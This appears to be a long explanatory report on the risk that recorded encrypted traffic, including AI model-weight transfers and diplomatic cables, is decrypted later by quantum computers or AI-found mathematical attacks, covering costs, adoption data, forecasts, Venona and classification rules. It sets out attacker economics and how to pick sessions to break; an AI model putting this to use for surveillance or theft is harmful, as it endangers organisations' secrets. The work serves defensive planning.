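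The authors think the biggest defence budgets could cover even the larger sum. This seems too generous. Only a handful of countries spend that much on their entire armed forces, and the sum would cover storing just one year's recordings for one year. By the second year there would be twice as much to store, even if traffic didn't grow. The 1% figure is more plausible, and the authors estimate that it would cost tens of billions of dollars in total over ten years.

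None of these figures includes the cost of getting access to the traffic. The model assumes an eavesdropper who already has access through a fibre tap, a cooperative internet provider or a presence in a data centre. Blanco-Romero and colleagues left this cost out because it varies so much. Russia, for instance, requires its internet providers to store traffic, so they bear much of the expense. But for AI secrets, tapping a private line between two data centres in a rival's territory may well be the largest cost.

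### A two-terabyte model

Suppose a company sends a model with 2 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, to another site. TLS 1.3 splits the 2-terabyte file into about 122 million records of up to 16,384 bytes and adds 22 bytes to each, which increases the total size by 0.13%. Storing the recording costs about $24 a year at the cloud price, or $10.50 once on tape. If the weights are worth $1 billion to the adversary today, the recording is worth $14–49 million on average by the earlier calculation, so the storage cost hardly matters.

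Storage cost matters more if the eavesdropper can't pick out the transfer from other traffic on the line. A 400-gigabit-per-second connection carries 2 terabytes in 40 seconds. Over a year it carries about 1.6 exabytes, which would cost $19 million a year to store. A finished model is easy to pick out on a quiet line, but less so on one always full of training traffic.

The number of key exchanges the attacker has to break depends on how the company sends the file. The table assumes one machine breaks one exchange per hour, a rate Blanco-Romero and colleagues call aggressive. They say current designs would take hours to days.

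| How the 2 terabytes travel | Exchanges to break | Time on one machine |
|---|---|---|
| One TLS 1.3 connection | 1 | 1 hour |
| 64 parallel TLS 1.3 connections | 64 | 2.7 days |
| SSH, new exchange every gigabyte | 2,000 | 83 days |
| SSH, new exchange every 10 megabytes | 200,000 | 23 years |
| SSH, new exchange every 127 kilobytes | About 16 million | About 1,800 years |

Key updates don't change the first row. The TLS 1.3 standard allows about 24 million full-size records under one key in the most common AES mode, so the sender would have to update the key five times during this transfer, but the attacker could compute all five new keys.

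The extra exchanges matter most for weights that have lost nearly all their value. With a one-year half-life, weights worth $1 billion today are worth about $1 million in ten years. An attacker would probably still break one exchange to get them, but breaking 2,000 would be profitable only if each cost less than about $500, and an early quantum computer will have more valuable uses. Breaking only some of the exchanges would leave large pieces of the model missing, and it would be unlikely to work well.

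Very frequent rekeying slows the transfer in a way that the study's bandwidth figures don't include, because SSH stops sending data during each key exchange. If every pause lasted 20 milliseconds, 16 million of them would add more than three and a half days to the transfer. With a key exchange every 10 megabytes, the pauses would add just over an hour.

### A stream of small messages

Staff emails, chats and document edits, by contrast, take up little storage but involve many key exchanges. Suppose a company's researchers open 10,000 short connections a day, each carrying 100 kilobytes. A year of this traffic takes up less than 0.4 terabytes and costs under $5 a year to store, but it contains 3.65 million separate key exchanges. A machine that breaks one an hour would break about 8,800 in a year, or about one in every 400.

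The attacker therefore has to choose among connections before reading any of them. The recording shows when traffic was sent, how much there was, and which addresses were communicating, and the client's opening message usually names the server in plain text. An attacker could start with connections to a document server on the night before a model launch, or with those between a laboratory and a government agency during a negotiation.

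The search could be easier if a company sends all its staff's traffic through one long-lived encrypted tunnel, because breaking a single key exchange might then expose hours of traffic. It could also be easier because decrypting some small sessions unlocks much more data, as when a server fetched the key to an encrypted file of model weights.

### How much web traffic already uses hybrid key exchange

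The opening messages also show which key exchange the two sides chose. Blanco-Romero and colleagues point out that an attacker can discard the sessions that used a post-quantum method and concentrate on the rest. As more of the internet migrates to post-quantum methods, an attacker has less to store and the remaining traffic stands out more.

The best public figures come from Cloudflare, whose network handles traffic for millions of websites. According to Cloudflare, the share of its visitors' traffic with post-quantum encryption rose from under 3% at the start of 2024 to over 60% in February 2026. By 29 September, roughly 70% of browser traffic had it, according to GeekRadar's *Cloudflare has two post-quantum charts. Only one counts requests* (2026).

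The share of requests using post-quantum key exchange is lower when automated traffic is included. TechnologyChecker reports 57.3% of all requests for the third quarter of 2026, up from 32.0% a year earlier. Bots made 35.5% of the requests. If the 70% figure holds for the rest, only about a third of automated requests used post-quantum key exchange. This estimate is rough because the two sources define their categories slightly differently. AI companies move a lot of data between machines without a browser, so the share that includes automated traffic may be the better guide to their traffic.

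A visit to a website behind Cloudflare also involves two encrypted connections, one from the visitor to Cloudflare and one from Cloudflare to the website's own server, called the origin. The second is far behind in adopting post-quantum key exchange. *Automatic Key Exchange* (Ahmad, Jamal and Krivit, 2026) reports that the share of origins supporting it grew from 0.5% in 2023 to 12.8% in September 2026. GeekRadar quotes a figure of about 15% from later that month. It also warns against subtracting 15% from 70% to find the share of visits that lose their protection halfway. The 70% is a share of requests, whereas the 15% is a share of servers, each counted once however busy it is.

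Part of the delay comes from message size. A hybrid key share is 1,216 bytes, compared with 32 for the usual elliptic-curve one, so the client's opening message no longer fits in a single packet. In an earlier Cloudflare test, about 0.34% of origins failed to connect when they received a hybrid key share. Cloudflare therefore opened with the old key share for years and used the hybrid only if the origin requested it. Some origins that supported the hybrid never requested it, so their connections with Cloudflare used breakable key exchange.

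Cloudflare now tests each origin in advance and starts with the hybrid wherever it works. Ahmad and colleagues say post-quantum connections to the origins tested so far have risen from about 25 billion to 45 billion a day. On 3 December, Cloudflare (2026) moved its deadline for becoming fully post-quantum, including signatures, from 2029 to 2027.

### Cloud companies and AI laboratories

Model weights mostly travel over links that Cloudflare doesn't measure. Blanco-Romero and colleagues summarise the large cloud companies' own descriptions of their progress, which are fairly general. Google has built post-quantum cryptography into its Chrome browser and internal services. Amazon offers hybrid key exchange on its load balancers, which distribute incoming connections among a customer's servers. Microsoft aims to complete its transition by 2033.

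Of these, only Google's statement covers internal traffic. Hybrid key exchange on a load balancer protects data on their way into a customer's service, but doesn't show how the data then move between Amazon's buildings. Microsoft's date is for its whole ecosystem, so particular links could be ready much sooner. All three companies also signed Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026) on 2 December, along with OpenAI and others. The joint statement supports faster migration but gives no dates for the signatories' own networks.

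In early December 2026, Polylane's *Are we post-quantum?*, a site that tests which key exchange a web server chooses, found hybrid post-quantum key exchange on 209 of 228 AI companies' websites, including OpenAI's and ChatGPT's. It found the same on 304 of 532 websites run by governments and public bodies. The websites of GitHub, where many programmers keep their code, and Microsoft 365 still chose the older method. These tests cover only browser connections, not the SSH connections that programmers often use to send code, or any connections inside a company.

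There is little evidence about the internal links beyond the deadline that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December. In their statement, the companies don't specify which systems count as critical, which key exchange protects weights sent between sites, or whether those links already use a hybrid. They must still have something to migrate, but it could be signatures, office software or the links that carry the weights. Some of those links may never have been at risk, because their keys were installed by hand.

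### Defences

Blanco-Romero and colleagues put post-quantum key exchange first and regard other defenses as ways to make the attack more expensive. In practice this means hybrid key exchange, which is available for both kinds of connection in the two-terabyte example. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, notes that OpenSSH now supports ML-KEM, as TLS does. The larger key share adds a little over a kilobyte to the opening message, which is negligible next to 2 terabytes.

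A public website has to keep accepting older clients, but a company sending weights between its own sites controls both ends and can configure them to refuse any connection that doesn't use the hybrid. Ahmad and colleagues warn that such a strict setting makes connections fail when the other end doesn't support the hybrid. For weight transfers, a failed connection is much better than one that quietly falls back to the old method.

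The study recommends turning off the RSA mode of TLS 1.2 and early data in TLS 1.3, because both let one broken key open many sessions. Disabling early data adds one round trip each time a client reconnects. Servers can also require a fresh key exchange whenever a client resumes a session, and let the leftover keys expire after five minutes instead of a day.

For links that can't yet use a hybrid, the authors favour frequent rekeying and larger elliptic-curve keys, because these add much more work for the attacker than for the defender. SSH can already rekey. TLS 1.3 can get the same effect only by opening new connections, although engineers are drafting an extension that would allow a fresh key exchange during a connection.

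Both measures assume that each break needs scarce time on a quantum computer. Ma (2026) writes in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* that the weaknesses the two companies reported probably affect the older methods that post-quantum cryptography is meant to replace. If one of these weaknesses led to an attack that runs on ordinary processors, an attacker could work on thousands of exchanges at once, and rekeying might add little protection.

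Encrypted Client Hello, which hides the server's name in the opening message, ranks lower. It makes small messages harder to sort if many websites share the same address, but it doesn't help protect a transfer between two known buildings. Padding is the weakest option. The team could use it to increase the recording of a 100-byte message from 30 times the message's size to 1,300 times, but the defender has to send every extra byte, and the effect on large files is negligible.

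None of these measures protects a recording that already exists, although the owner can still change any passwords and keys it contains.

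## Forecasts of when recorded traffic could be decrypted

Recorded traffic stays secret until someone can break the key exchange that protected it. Until late 2026, almost every forecast of when that might happen was about quantum hardware. AI models have since found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption now in use, so recordings might become readable before anyone builds a large quantum computer.

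### The expert survey

The best-known forecast, and the source of the arrival curves used earlier, is the *Quantum Threat Timeline Report*, which Michele Mosca and Marco Piani produce for the Global Risk Institute, a Canadian body that studies financial risk. For the 2025 edition, they asked 26 experts how likely it was that someone would build a quantum computer able to factor a 2,048-bit RSA number within 24 hours. The experts chose a range of probabilities for each of several periods. The average chance within ten years is 28% using the bottom of each expert's range and 49% using the top.

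The ranges therefore reflect the width of the bands, not disagreement among the experts. An average of 28–49% could come from 26 people who all put the probability a little below 50%, or from a group split between estimates near 0% and near 100%.

The 2024 edition, with 32 experts, gave a 19–34% chance within ten years, so the estimate rose by almost half in one year. Changes in the panel may explain some of the rise.

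A machine that needs a month to break a key would fail the survey's 24-hour test, but it could still decrypt a recorded transfer of model weights. Most recorded TLS 1.3 sessions also rely on elliptic curves, which are easier for a quantum computer to break than the RSA keys in the survey's question. Both facts suggest that the first decryption could come earlier than the survey implies. However, the first capable machine may belong to a company or university with no interest in decrypting recorded traffic.

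### What a quantum computer would need

The best qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, make an error roughly once in a thousand operations, and breaking a key takes many millions of operations. Engineers plan to handle these errors with error correction, which combines hundreds of physical qubits into one reliable "logical" qubit. In 2019, Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that factoring a 2,048-bit RSA number would take 20 million physical qubits and eight hours. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (Gidney, 2025) lowered the estimate to under a million qubits, with a running time of under a week. Gidney assumed hardware of the same quality, so the twentyfold reduction in qubits came entirely from better methods.

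Elliptic curves take fewer qubits to break. In March 2026, Babbush and colleagues at Google estimated in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* that under 500,000 superconducting qubits could break a 256-bit curve in minutes. In another 2026 paper, *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*, Cain and colleagues estimated that about 26,000 trapped atoms could do it in a few days. The atom-based computer would be much slower, but the extra days probably matter little to someone who has kept a recording for years.

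Google's Willow chip, announced in December 2024, had 105 qubits. Reaching 500,000 would take about twelve doublings, or until around 2037 if the number doubled every year. The atomic route looks closer. In 2025 physicists at Caltech held 6,100 atoms in one array, almost a quarter of 26,000. But holding atoms in place is far easier than running an error-corrected computation on them for days, and nobody knows how long engineers will take to achieve that.

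Some models assume that AI will speed up this work. Grover and colleagues assume that hardware and AI-dependent software both improve exponentially, and so estimate a 50% risk to RSA by 2030–2032. They intend the model to be rerun as evidence comes in, and its dates depend heavily on the growth rates they chose. The trend calculation in *Quantum Horizon*, which rests on different assumptions, centres on 2052.

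### Deadlines are not forecasts

People often mistake migration deadlines for predictions. Google recommends migrating by 2029, which Sabin notes is a year earlier than the widely held deadline of 2030, but this doesn't mean Google expects a CRQC in 2029. On the curves fitted to the survey, the chance of one within three years is only about 3–11%. For a company that handles other people's secrets, that chance may be reason enough to finish migrating by 2029.

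A deadline also depends on how fast an organisation can move. Matishak and Martin report that the executive order of June 2026 gives US agencies until 2035 to complete their migration, but only until 2030 for key exchange on the most important systems. The 2035 date reflects how much old equipment large bureaucracies have, and it isn't a sign that the government thinks recordings are safe until then. Purchasing rules start sooner for the same reason. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that new purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027.

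Deadlines are more informative when they change suddenly, especially if the organisation changing them knows something that others don't. That happened in December 2026.

### The case against expecting a quantum computer soon

Gutmann and Neuhaus (2025) make the sceptics' case in *Replication of Quantum Factorisation Records with an 8-bit Home Computer, an Abacus, and a Dog*. They matched the published quantum factoring records with a home computer from 1981, an abacus, and a dog that barked three times to give a factor of 15. They also found that the quantum experimenters had made the problems much easier. Some had picked a number whose two prime factors were almost equal, which made them easy to find near its square root. Others had used the known answer to simplify the calculation.

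Three decades after Shor published his algorithm, quantum computers had not factored any number that a schoolchild would find hard to factor, at least without this kind of help. With no upward trend to extrapolate, forecasters had to base their estimates on machines that nobody had built. Gutmann and Neuhaus proposed that future factoring claims use random numbers of a reasonable size whose factors the experimenters don't know in advance.

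The usual reply is that factoring records are a poor measure of progress. In *Why haven't quantum computers factored 21 yet?* (2025), Gidney calculated that factoring 21 takes over a hundred times as many two-qubit operations as factoring 15, which is unusually easy. A machine without error correction accumulates too many errors to complete that many operations. Once error correction works at scale, quantum computers should quickly progress to much larger numbers, so the record could stay very low until shortly before they can decrypt recorded traffic.

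On this view, a better measure of progress is whether errors become rarer as engineers use more physical qubits for each logical one. Google's team showed that they do on Willow, where the error rate roughly halved with each increase in the size of the logical qubit. This is good evidence that error correction works, but we can't infer from it how long it will take to build a machine several thousand times larger.

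Someone protecting model weights needs the sceptics to be right for only a few more years, and the survey results mostly support their view over that period. Keeping a diplomatic cable secret for 25 years would require them to be right into the 2050s. Their argument also covers only hardware, so it doesn't rule out earlier decryption through new mathematics.

### Weaknesses that AI models found in current encryption

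By the summer of 2026, AI models could do original work in breaking codes. In July, Anthropic described an attack that its model Claude Mythos Preview had developed on HAWK, a candidate for a post-quantum signature standard that had survived two years of expert review. The model worked for about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000, and reduced the work needed to break a small version from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. Larger versions were still impractical to break, and nobody was using HAWK yet. Anthropic said that a year earlier, models had been unable to attack even the most basic ciphers.

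The announcements of December 2026 concerned encryption that people use. In a joint statement on 2 December, the NSA, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House's cyber director wrote that the latest AI models had solved some of the hardest open problems in mathematics, and that this ability had "real implications" for cryptography. After consulting the AI companies, they concluded that the companies' discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

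In its own release the same day, the NSA was less comforting. It described the discoveries and existing concerns about quantum computing, taken together, as "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. The two descriptions are compatible, since a threat can be significant without being both immediate and widespread.

Neither document named the affected algorithms, but the NSA's accompanying guidance told operators to find and remove several methods, including some that protect websites. Matishak and Martin point out that none of those methods is approved for US national security systems, and that the guidance doesn't describe them as broken. The guidance also suggests 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for systems that can't be upgraded yet, which would be strange advice if the NSA knew of a practical attack on RSA at every key size.

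Eight companies backed the government the same day: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. Their joint statement is two sentences long and does not mention the discoveries.

Many people assumed that the warning was about the lattice cryptography papers Anthropic had published two days earlier. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI clarified that the weaknesses they had reported to the government were unrelated to those papers. The post-quantum standards use different mathematics, which does not have these weaknesses. The companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries.

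There is some outside confirmation of the discovery, which matters because AI companies have a commercial interest in making their models sound powerful. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed. He called the discovery new and valid, but not an immediate threat.

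### How much the discoveries change the forecast

OpenAI, Anthropic and the government have not disclosed whether the companies' discoveries only weaken the mathematical assumptions behind current cryptography standards or break them completely (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*).

On ordinary computers, the best publicly known attack on a 256-bit elliptic curve takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. Suppose an AI model found a method that took 2¹⁰⁰ steps. It would be 268 million times faster and would alarm cryptographers, but computers performing a billion billion steps per second would still need about 40,000 years to break one key exchange. The same computers would need only about 20 minutes with a method that took 2⁷⁰ steps.

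The government's advice to move to post-quantum cryptography would make little sense if the weaknesses were in AES, because the move replaces key exchange and signatures but leaves AES in place. RSA and elliptic curves are the obvious candidates, and of the two, only a break of elliptic curves would allow recorded TLS 1.3 sessions to be decrypted.

Anthropic and OpenAI, which know the details, brought their own migrations forward by years. That is a costly change to make for a purely theoretical result, which suggests they take seriously the possibility of a practical attack within a few years. But they had also just urged everyone else to hurry, and keeping their old schedules would have looked bad.

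The two companies found weaknesses separately, within months of each other. When two groups make a discovery independently, a third could usually make it too, and the companies noted that "American labs are not the only research labs". An intelligence service that found a practical attack would have good reason to keep it secret.

This makes mathematical attacks much harder to forecast than quantum computers. Building a quantum computer takes specialised equipment and many physicists, and outsiders can follow much of the progress in published results. A new algorithm might exist only in a few files. Experts quoted in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) said on 3 December that there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. The public record contains no such evidence, but it would probably look much the same for some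 time after a successful attack.

No one can yet responsibly estimate the probability. The 5% yearly rate used earlier to illustrate a mathematical attack could be too high or too low. If the companies or the government named the affected methods and the number of steps an attack takes, outsiders could estimate the probability much more precisely.

### Anthropic's attack on structured lattices

The papers that Anthropic published on 30 November concern the mathematics behind ML-KEM. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had shown the results to several outside cryptographers, who assessed the work under the name Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG).

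ML-KEM uses structured lattices, whose repeating algebraic pattern keeps keys small and calculations fast. Cryptographers have long worried that the pattern might also help an attacker. The best practical attacks don't use it, but Anthropic's attack does, and it runs in quasi-polynomial time on a quantum computer.

The term describes how quickly the work grows as the problem gets bigger. Let n be the size of each structured block in the lattice. For a fixed number of blocks, CIRG gives the running time as n raised to a power proportional to log n. The table compares the simplest formula of this kind, n^(log₂ n), with an exponential one, 2^(n/4). The exponential was chosen so that both start at the same value, and neither formula measures the work a real attack would take.

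| Block size n | Exponential growth | Quasi-polynomial growth |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2⁶⁴ steps | 2⁶⁴ steps |
| 512 | 2¹²⁸ steps | 2⁸¹ steps |
| 1,024 | 2²⁵⁶ steps | 2¹⁰⁰ steps |

Doubling the block size squares the attacker's work if that work grows exponentially, but adds much less if the growth is quasi-polynomial, so larger blocks then provide much less extra security.

ML-KEM keeps n at 256 and reaches higher security levels by using more blocks (two, three or four) rather than bigger ones. The number of blocks also appears in the exponent of the attack's running time. CIRG estimates that even for the smallest version of ML-KEM, the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, whereas guessing a 128-bit AES key by brute force takes 2¹²⁸ ordinary steps.

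The attack therefore has no practical effect at the sizes in use. A vastly smaller quantum computer would break elliptic curves, so CIRG warns against delaying migration. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre agreed that the research doesn't threaten post-quantum cryptography and told organisations to continue on existing timelines (Woollacott, 2026, *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*). The NSA's guidance left the lattice standards unchanged.

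The long-term outlook is less certain. Matishak and Martin quote Anthropic as writing that the results "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices". These papers show that the structure helps attackers in principle, which was not known before, and many capable people and AI models will try to make it help in practice. CIRG also mentions separate attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers. They use an AI result from OpenAI, and their running time grows slightly more slowly than exponentially.

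Anthropic reported no improvement in attacks on unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthened the theory behind them. These findings might favor switching to unstructured lattices, which are slower but have less for an attacker to exploit, though a claim made in August 2026 is a reason for caution. Daniel Simon, whose work in the 1990s inspired Shor's algorithm, announced what he said was a fast quantum method, which would have threatened unstructured lattices most directly. *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026) recounts that three researchers proved nine days later that the algorithm could not work as claimed. A similar claim in 2024 had also failed within days.

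Close examination of the method has produced two failed attacks and one impractical one, which is a decent record. Other candidates in the competition that produced ML-KEM did worse. During the competition, researchers broke one of them, SIKE, in an hour on a laptop.

### What a recording made under ML-KEM depends on

Someone who records ML-KEM traffic today hopes that a practical attack on it will be found while the contents still matter. The chance seems small over a year or two, but nobody can be very confident about 25 years, particularly with AI models doing some of the searching. The standard defense is hybrid key exchange, which combines ML-KEM with a second method, and how much it helps depends on that method.

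Most hybrids combine ML-KEM with an elliptic curve, and someone will probably be able to break the curve before a long-lived secret expires. Suppose a diplomatic cable must stay secret for 25 years, and there is a 90% chance that someone builds a CRQC in that period. Suppose there is also a 10% chance that someone finds a practical attack on ML-KEM, and the same chance for a second post-quantum method. Both 10% figures are guesses, and the table treats all the events as independent.

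| Key exchange | Readable if attacks on post-quantum methods run on ordinary computers | Readable if they need a quantum computer |
|---|---|---|
| Elliptic curve alone | 90% | 90% |
| ML-KEM alone | 10% | 9% |
| Elliptic curve and ML-KEM | 9% | 9% |
| ML-KEM and a second post-quantum method | 1% | 0.9% |

Adding an elliptic curve to ML-KEM does little to protect the cable. It gives no protection against an improved version of Anthropic's attack, because any machine that could run that attack could also break the elliptic curve.

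The same hybrid helps much more with model weights. Suppose the weights need protection for 18 months, and in that time there is a 3% chance of a CRQC and a 1% chance of an attack on ML-KEM that runs on ordinary computers. Adding the elliptic curve then reduces the risk from 1% to 0.03%. That benefit would shrink or disappear if the weaknesses reported in December turned out to allow a practical attack on elliptic curves.

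For the longest-lived secrets, it makes sense to combine two post-quantum methods that use different mathematics, and perhaps keep the elliptic-curve method as a third. CIRG encourages hybrids with different mathematical foundations and wants standards bodies to approve more methods. One candidate is HQC, which NIST, the US standards agency, selected in March 2025 as a backup to ML-KEM. HQC relies on error-correcting codes instead of lattices and would add a few kilobytes to each connection.

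The 1% in the table is probably too optimistic, since an AI model that can break one of these methods might well break the other. A ministry with a few fixed sites can avoid the problem by installing symmetric keys by hand.

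## The historical and legal record on government communications

The earlier examples assumed that diplomatic cables had to stay secret for 25 years, and with that figure the cables failed Mosca's inequality on almost any forecast. The assumption can be checked against what a government gained from reading another's old messages, and against the rules governments follow when they release their own.

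### Soviet cables and the Venona project

In 1939 the US Army began systematically copying encrypted telegrams between Moscow and Soviet missions in the United States, although it couldn't read them. Its codebreakers were concentrating on Japan, Germany and Italy, so they put the Soviet messages aside for future study, according to a once top-secret history that Robert Louis Benson and Cecil Phillips wrote for the NSA (1995).

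Collecting the messages took few people. The radio station in Texas that did much of the early copying had about 11 enlisted men. The telegraph company RCA also let the Army photograph telegrams on its premises, and the officer in charge was officially there on a course of study. Hatch (2022) explains in *VENONA* that after the United States entered the war, censors received two copies of every international telegram and passed one copy of each encrypted message to the Army. The NSA later inherited the archive, which holds 700,000 messages.

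Serious work on the Soviet messages began on 1 February 1943, when Gene Grabeel, who had been a schoolteacher a few weeks earlier, started sorting them with one colleague. According to the NSA's *Venona Story* (2019), analysts found that the messages came from five groups of users: trade officials, diplomats, the KGB, and the army and naval branches of military intelligence. The project eventually became known as Venona.

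Soviet clerks encrypted each message by replacing words and phrases with numbers from a codebook, then adding random numbers from a one-time pad, a set of pages that only the sender and receiver held. As long as they used each page only once, no amount of computing power could break the encryption. But under pressure from the German advance on Moscow, the Soviet printers produced about 35,000 duplicate pages, according to Cryptologic Almanac's *VENONA*, a short NSA history. They sent the duplicates to offices far apart, presumably hoping that nobody would compare the messages.

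Suppose two clerks used the same page to encrypt the code numbers 2741 and 5093, and the random number on the page was 8316. They added it digit by digit without carrying, which gave 0057 and 3309. An eavesdropper who subtracts the second result from the first, digit by digit without borrowing, gets 7758. Subtracting 5093 from 2741 in the same way also gives 7758, because the random number cancels out. The analysts still had to work out both code numbers from their difference, and then what the numbers meant, without having seen the codebook.

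Lieutenant Richard Hallock found the first signs of reuse in trade messages in October 1943. In 1946 Meredith Gardner, a linguist, first read parts of KGB messages from 1944, and that December he read one that listed leading scientists on the atomic bomb project. Between 1947 and 1952, analysts broke nearly all the readable KGB messages from 1944 and 1945. The 1942 and 1943 messages used a harder codebook, and analysts needed another breakthrough, in 1953 and 1954, to read them.

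The share they could read depended on how many duplicate pages the clerks had used:

| Messages | Share read |
|---|---|
| KGB, New York to Moscow, 1942 | 1.8% |
| KGB, New York to Moscow, 1943 | 15% |
| KGB, New York to Moscow, 1944 | 49% |
| KGB, Washington to Moscow, 1945 | 1.5% |
| Naval intelligence, between Washington and Moscow, 1943 | About 50% |

Analysts never read any of the KGB's New York messages from 1939 to 1941. Over the whole period, Hatch counts about 2,000 solved messages out of 8,000 from the KGB, and 500 out of 7,000 from military intelligence. The NSA translated about 3,000 messages, or 0.4% of the archive, many of them only in part. The share is low partly because most of the archive was trade traffic that nobody wanted to translate.

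### Which contents still mattered

The trade messages described equipment and supplies that the United States was sending to the Soviet Union. Cryptologic Almanac says that the trade and foreign ministry messages were not considered to have intelligence value, and that they were used mainly to help analysts break the KGB's messages. Some of the KGB's reports were also out of date by the time analysts read them. One that Gardner read in December 1946 discussed the 1944 presidential election.

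The names of agents had kept their value much better, because someone who spied for Moscow in 1944 might still be spying in 1949, perhaps in a more senior job. In the summer of 1949, the FBI used messages about five years old to identify Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had passed on atomic bomb secrets. It had identified Judith Coplon, a Justice Department employee, early that year, and arrested her in March as she tried to hand over what she believed was a classified document. The decrypted messages identified more than 200 people connected with Soviet intelligence.

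These cases fit Mosca's inequality fairly well. For a message sent in 1944 and readable in 1947, Z, the time until the encryption could be broken, was three years. Shipment details needed to stay secret for less time than that and an agent's identity for longer, so only the exposure of the identity mattered.

Moscow learned of the project early, from a spy in the codebreakers' office and from Kim Philby, a British intelligence officer who received summaries of the translations. It could stop reusing pads, but it couldn't retrieve the messages the Americans already had. For agents named in those messages, it could only arrange an escape, as it did for the British diplomats Guy Burgess and Donald Maclean.

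Each new translation became less valuable over time, according to *The VENONA Intercepts*, a history from the US Department of Energy's OSTI. But the FBI, the CIA and British intelligence kept asking the NSA to continue, hoping to identify more agents. The NSA issued 39 new translations in the last two years or so before the project closed on 1 October 1980. By then the earliest messages were about 40 years old, and many of the remaining suspects were probably dead or no longer worth pursuing.

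Keeping Venona secret also limited what the Americans could do with the messages. They identified Theodore Hall, another atomic spy, but could not prosecute him without revealing the decrypted messages in court. A government with a secret quantum computer would face the same problem. If it acted on everything it read, its rivals would soon guess how it knew and move to quantum-resistant encryption faster.

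### What Venona can't show about quantum decryption

Venona depended on a Soviet mistake, the reuse of one-time pad pages, and on a lot of patient analysis. The analysts used no supercomputer and made their main breakthroughs without a captured codebook. Messages encrypted with pad pages that were used only once are still unreadable, and a quantum computer wouldn't help, because a properly used one-time pad has no mathematical structure to attack.

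The low share of messages read is therefore a poor guide to how much recorded internet traffic an attacker with a CRQC could read, since that attacker doesn't need anyone to have made a mistake. Software could search the decrypted traffic in hours, whereas Gardner and his colleagues spent decades on 3,000 messages.

Venona is also only one case, and it is famous because it succeeded. Intelligence agencies have presumably kept many archives of encrypted messages they never read, and they have had little reason to publish histories of those. So we can learn from Venona which kinds of information keep their value, but not how often storing messages that one can't yet read is worthwhile.

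### How long governments keep their own secrets

*Executive Order 13526* (ISOO, 2009), which President Obama signed in December 2009, sets the American classification rules. An official who classifies a document must choose a date or event for its release, based on how long the information will stay sensitive. An official who can't determine an earlier date marks the document for release in 10 years, or in up to 25 if the contents seem to need it.

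Records of permanent historical value are then released automatically at the end of the year in which they turn 25, even if nobody has reviewed them, unless an agency obtains an exemption. The section on automatic declassification, which the White House (2010) published separately, allows fewer exemptions as records get older:

| Age of record | What an agency can still keep secret |
|---|---|
| 25 years | Human sources, and intelligence methods in use or under development; help with weapons of mass destruction; US code systems; advanced weapons technology; war plans still in effect; information that would seriously harm foreign relations or ongoing diplomacy; current weaknesses in systems and infrastructure; protection of the president and others; information covered by certain laws and treaties |
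| 50 years | Identities of human sources; key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction; other specific information in extraordinary cases |
| 75 years | Only specific information that an agency proposes to keep secret and an interagency panel formally approves |

France has similar rules. *Délais de communicabilité des archives publiques*, a table from the regional archive Archives d'Alsace, lists a waiting period of 25 years for papers on government deliberations and the conduct of foreign relations, and 50 years for defence secrets and documents touching the state's fundamental interests in foreign policy. Defence secrets that could harm an identifiable person stay closed for 100 years, or until 25 years after that person's death if that comes sooner, according to a guide from the Département de Vaucluse. France never releases information that would help someone make, use or locate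 weapons of mass destruction, according to a summary from the French Sénat.

Both countries thus keep information about people and weapon designs secret for much longer than policy discussions. The information in the Venona messages lost its value in roughly the same order.

### Why these periods are upper bounds

The law probably keeps most documents secret for much longer than their contents would be useful to a rival. Officials have little reason to release anything early, because someone may lose a job if a released paper causes harm, but few people notice when a harmless one stays secret for another decade.

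The rules can also keep a fact classified longer for reasons unrelated to the fact itself. A document that draws on several classified sources takes the longest period among them. Papers filed together as a block wait until the newest is 25 years old, so a note from the start of a ten-year negotiation could wait 35 years. Agencies can take up to five more years over records in formats that are hard to review. Leaked information does not automatically lose its classification, even if it has been published and rivals can read it.

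Officials also have to consider what happens if everyone can read a document, whereas an attacker who decrypts a recording will usually keep the contents private. An ambassador's rude remark about an allied prime minister might cause a crisis if published, but be of little use to a third country that already knew the two disliked each other.

An estimate that uses 25 years for every diplomatic message will be too high on average. For routine messages, the 10-year default may be a better ceiling. Some records keep their value for longer than 25 years, which is why the exemptions exist, and officials sometimes underestimate how long a secret will matter.

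### Evidence that governments harvest encrypted traffic

The strongest evidence of present-day harvesting comes from published rules. In 2013, *The Guardian* published the NSA's 2009 procedures for communications collected under a major surveillance law. The procedures let the agency keep encrypted messages for as long as it was trying to break them or could use them to break others. Congress passed a similar exception in 2014. Section 309 of the Intelligence Authorization Act for 2015 generally sets a five-year limit on how long agencies can keep certain communications that they collect without a court order, but it exempts encrypted messages.

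An agency wouldn't need such an exception unless it expected some encrypted messages to become useful after years in storage. These rules allow the NSA to keep encrypted messages but don't show how much it keeps. They also apply only to the United States, though Russia and China are probably no more restrained.

There is also good evidence that governments can intercept the traffic. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, showed that GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, was tapping transatlantic fibre-optic cables. *The Guardian* reported in 2013 that GCHQ stored the contents of communications for three days and information about who was communicating for 30 days. The three-day limit suggests that the agency was selecting what to keep. Storage has become much cheaper since then, but selection would still make sense for a long-term archive.

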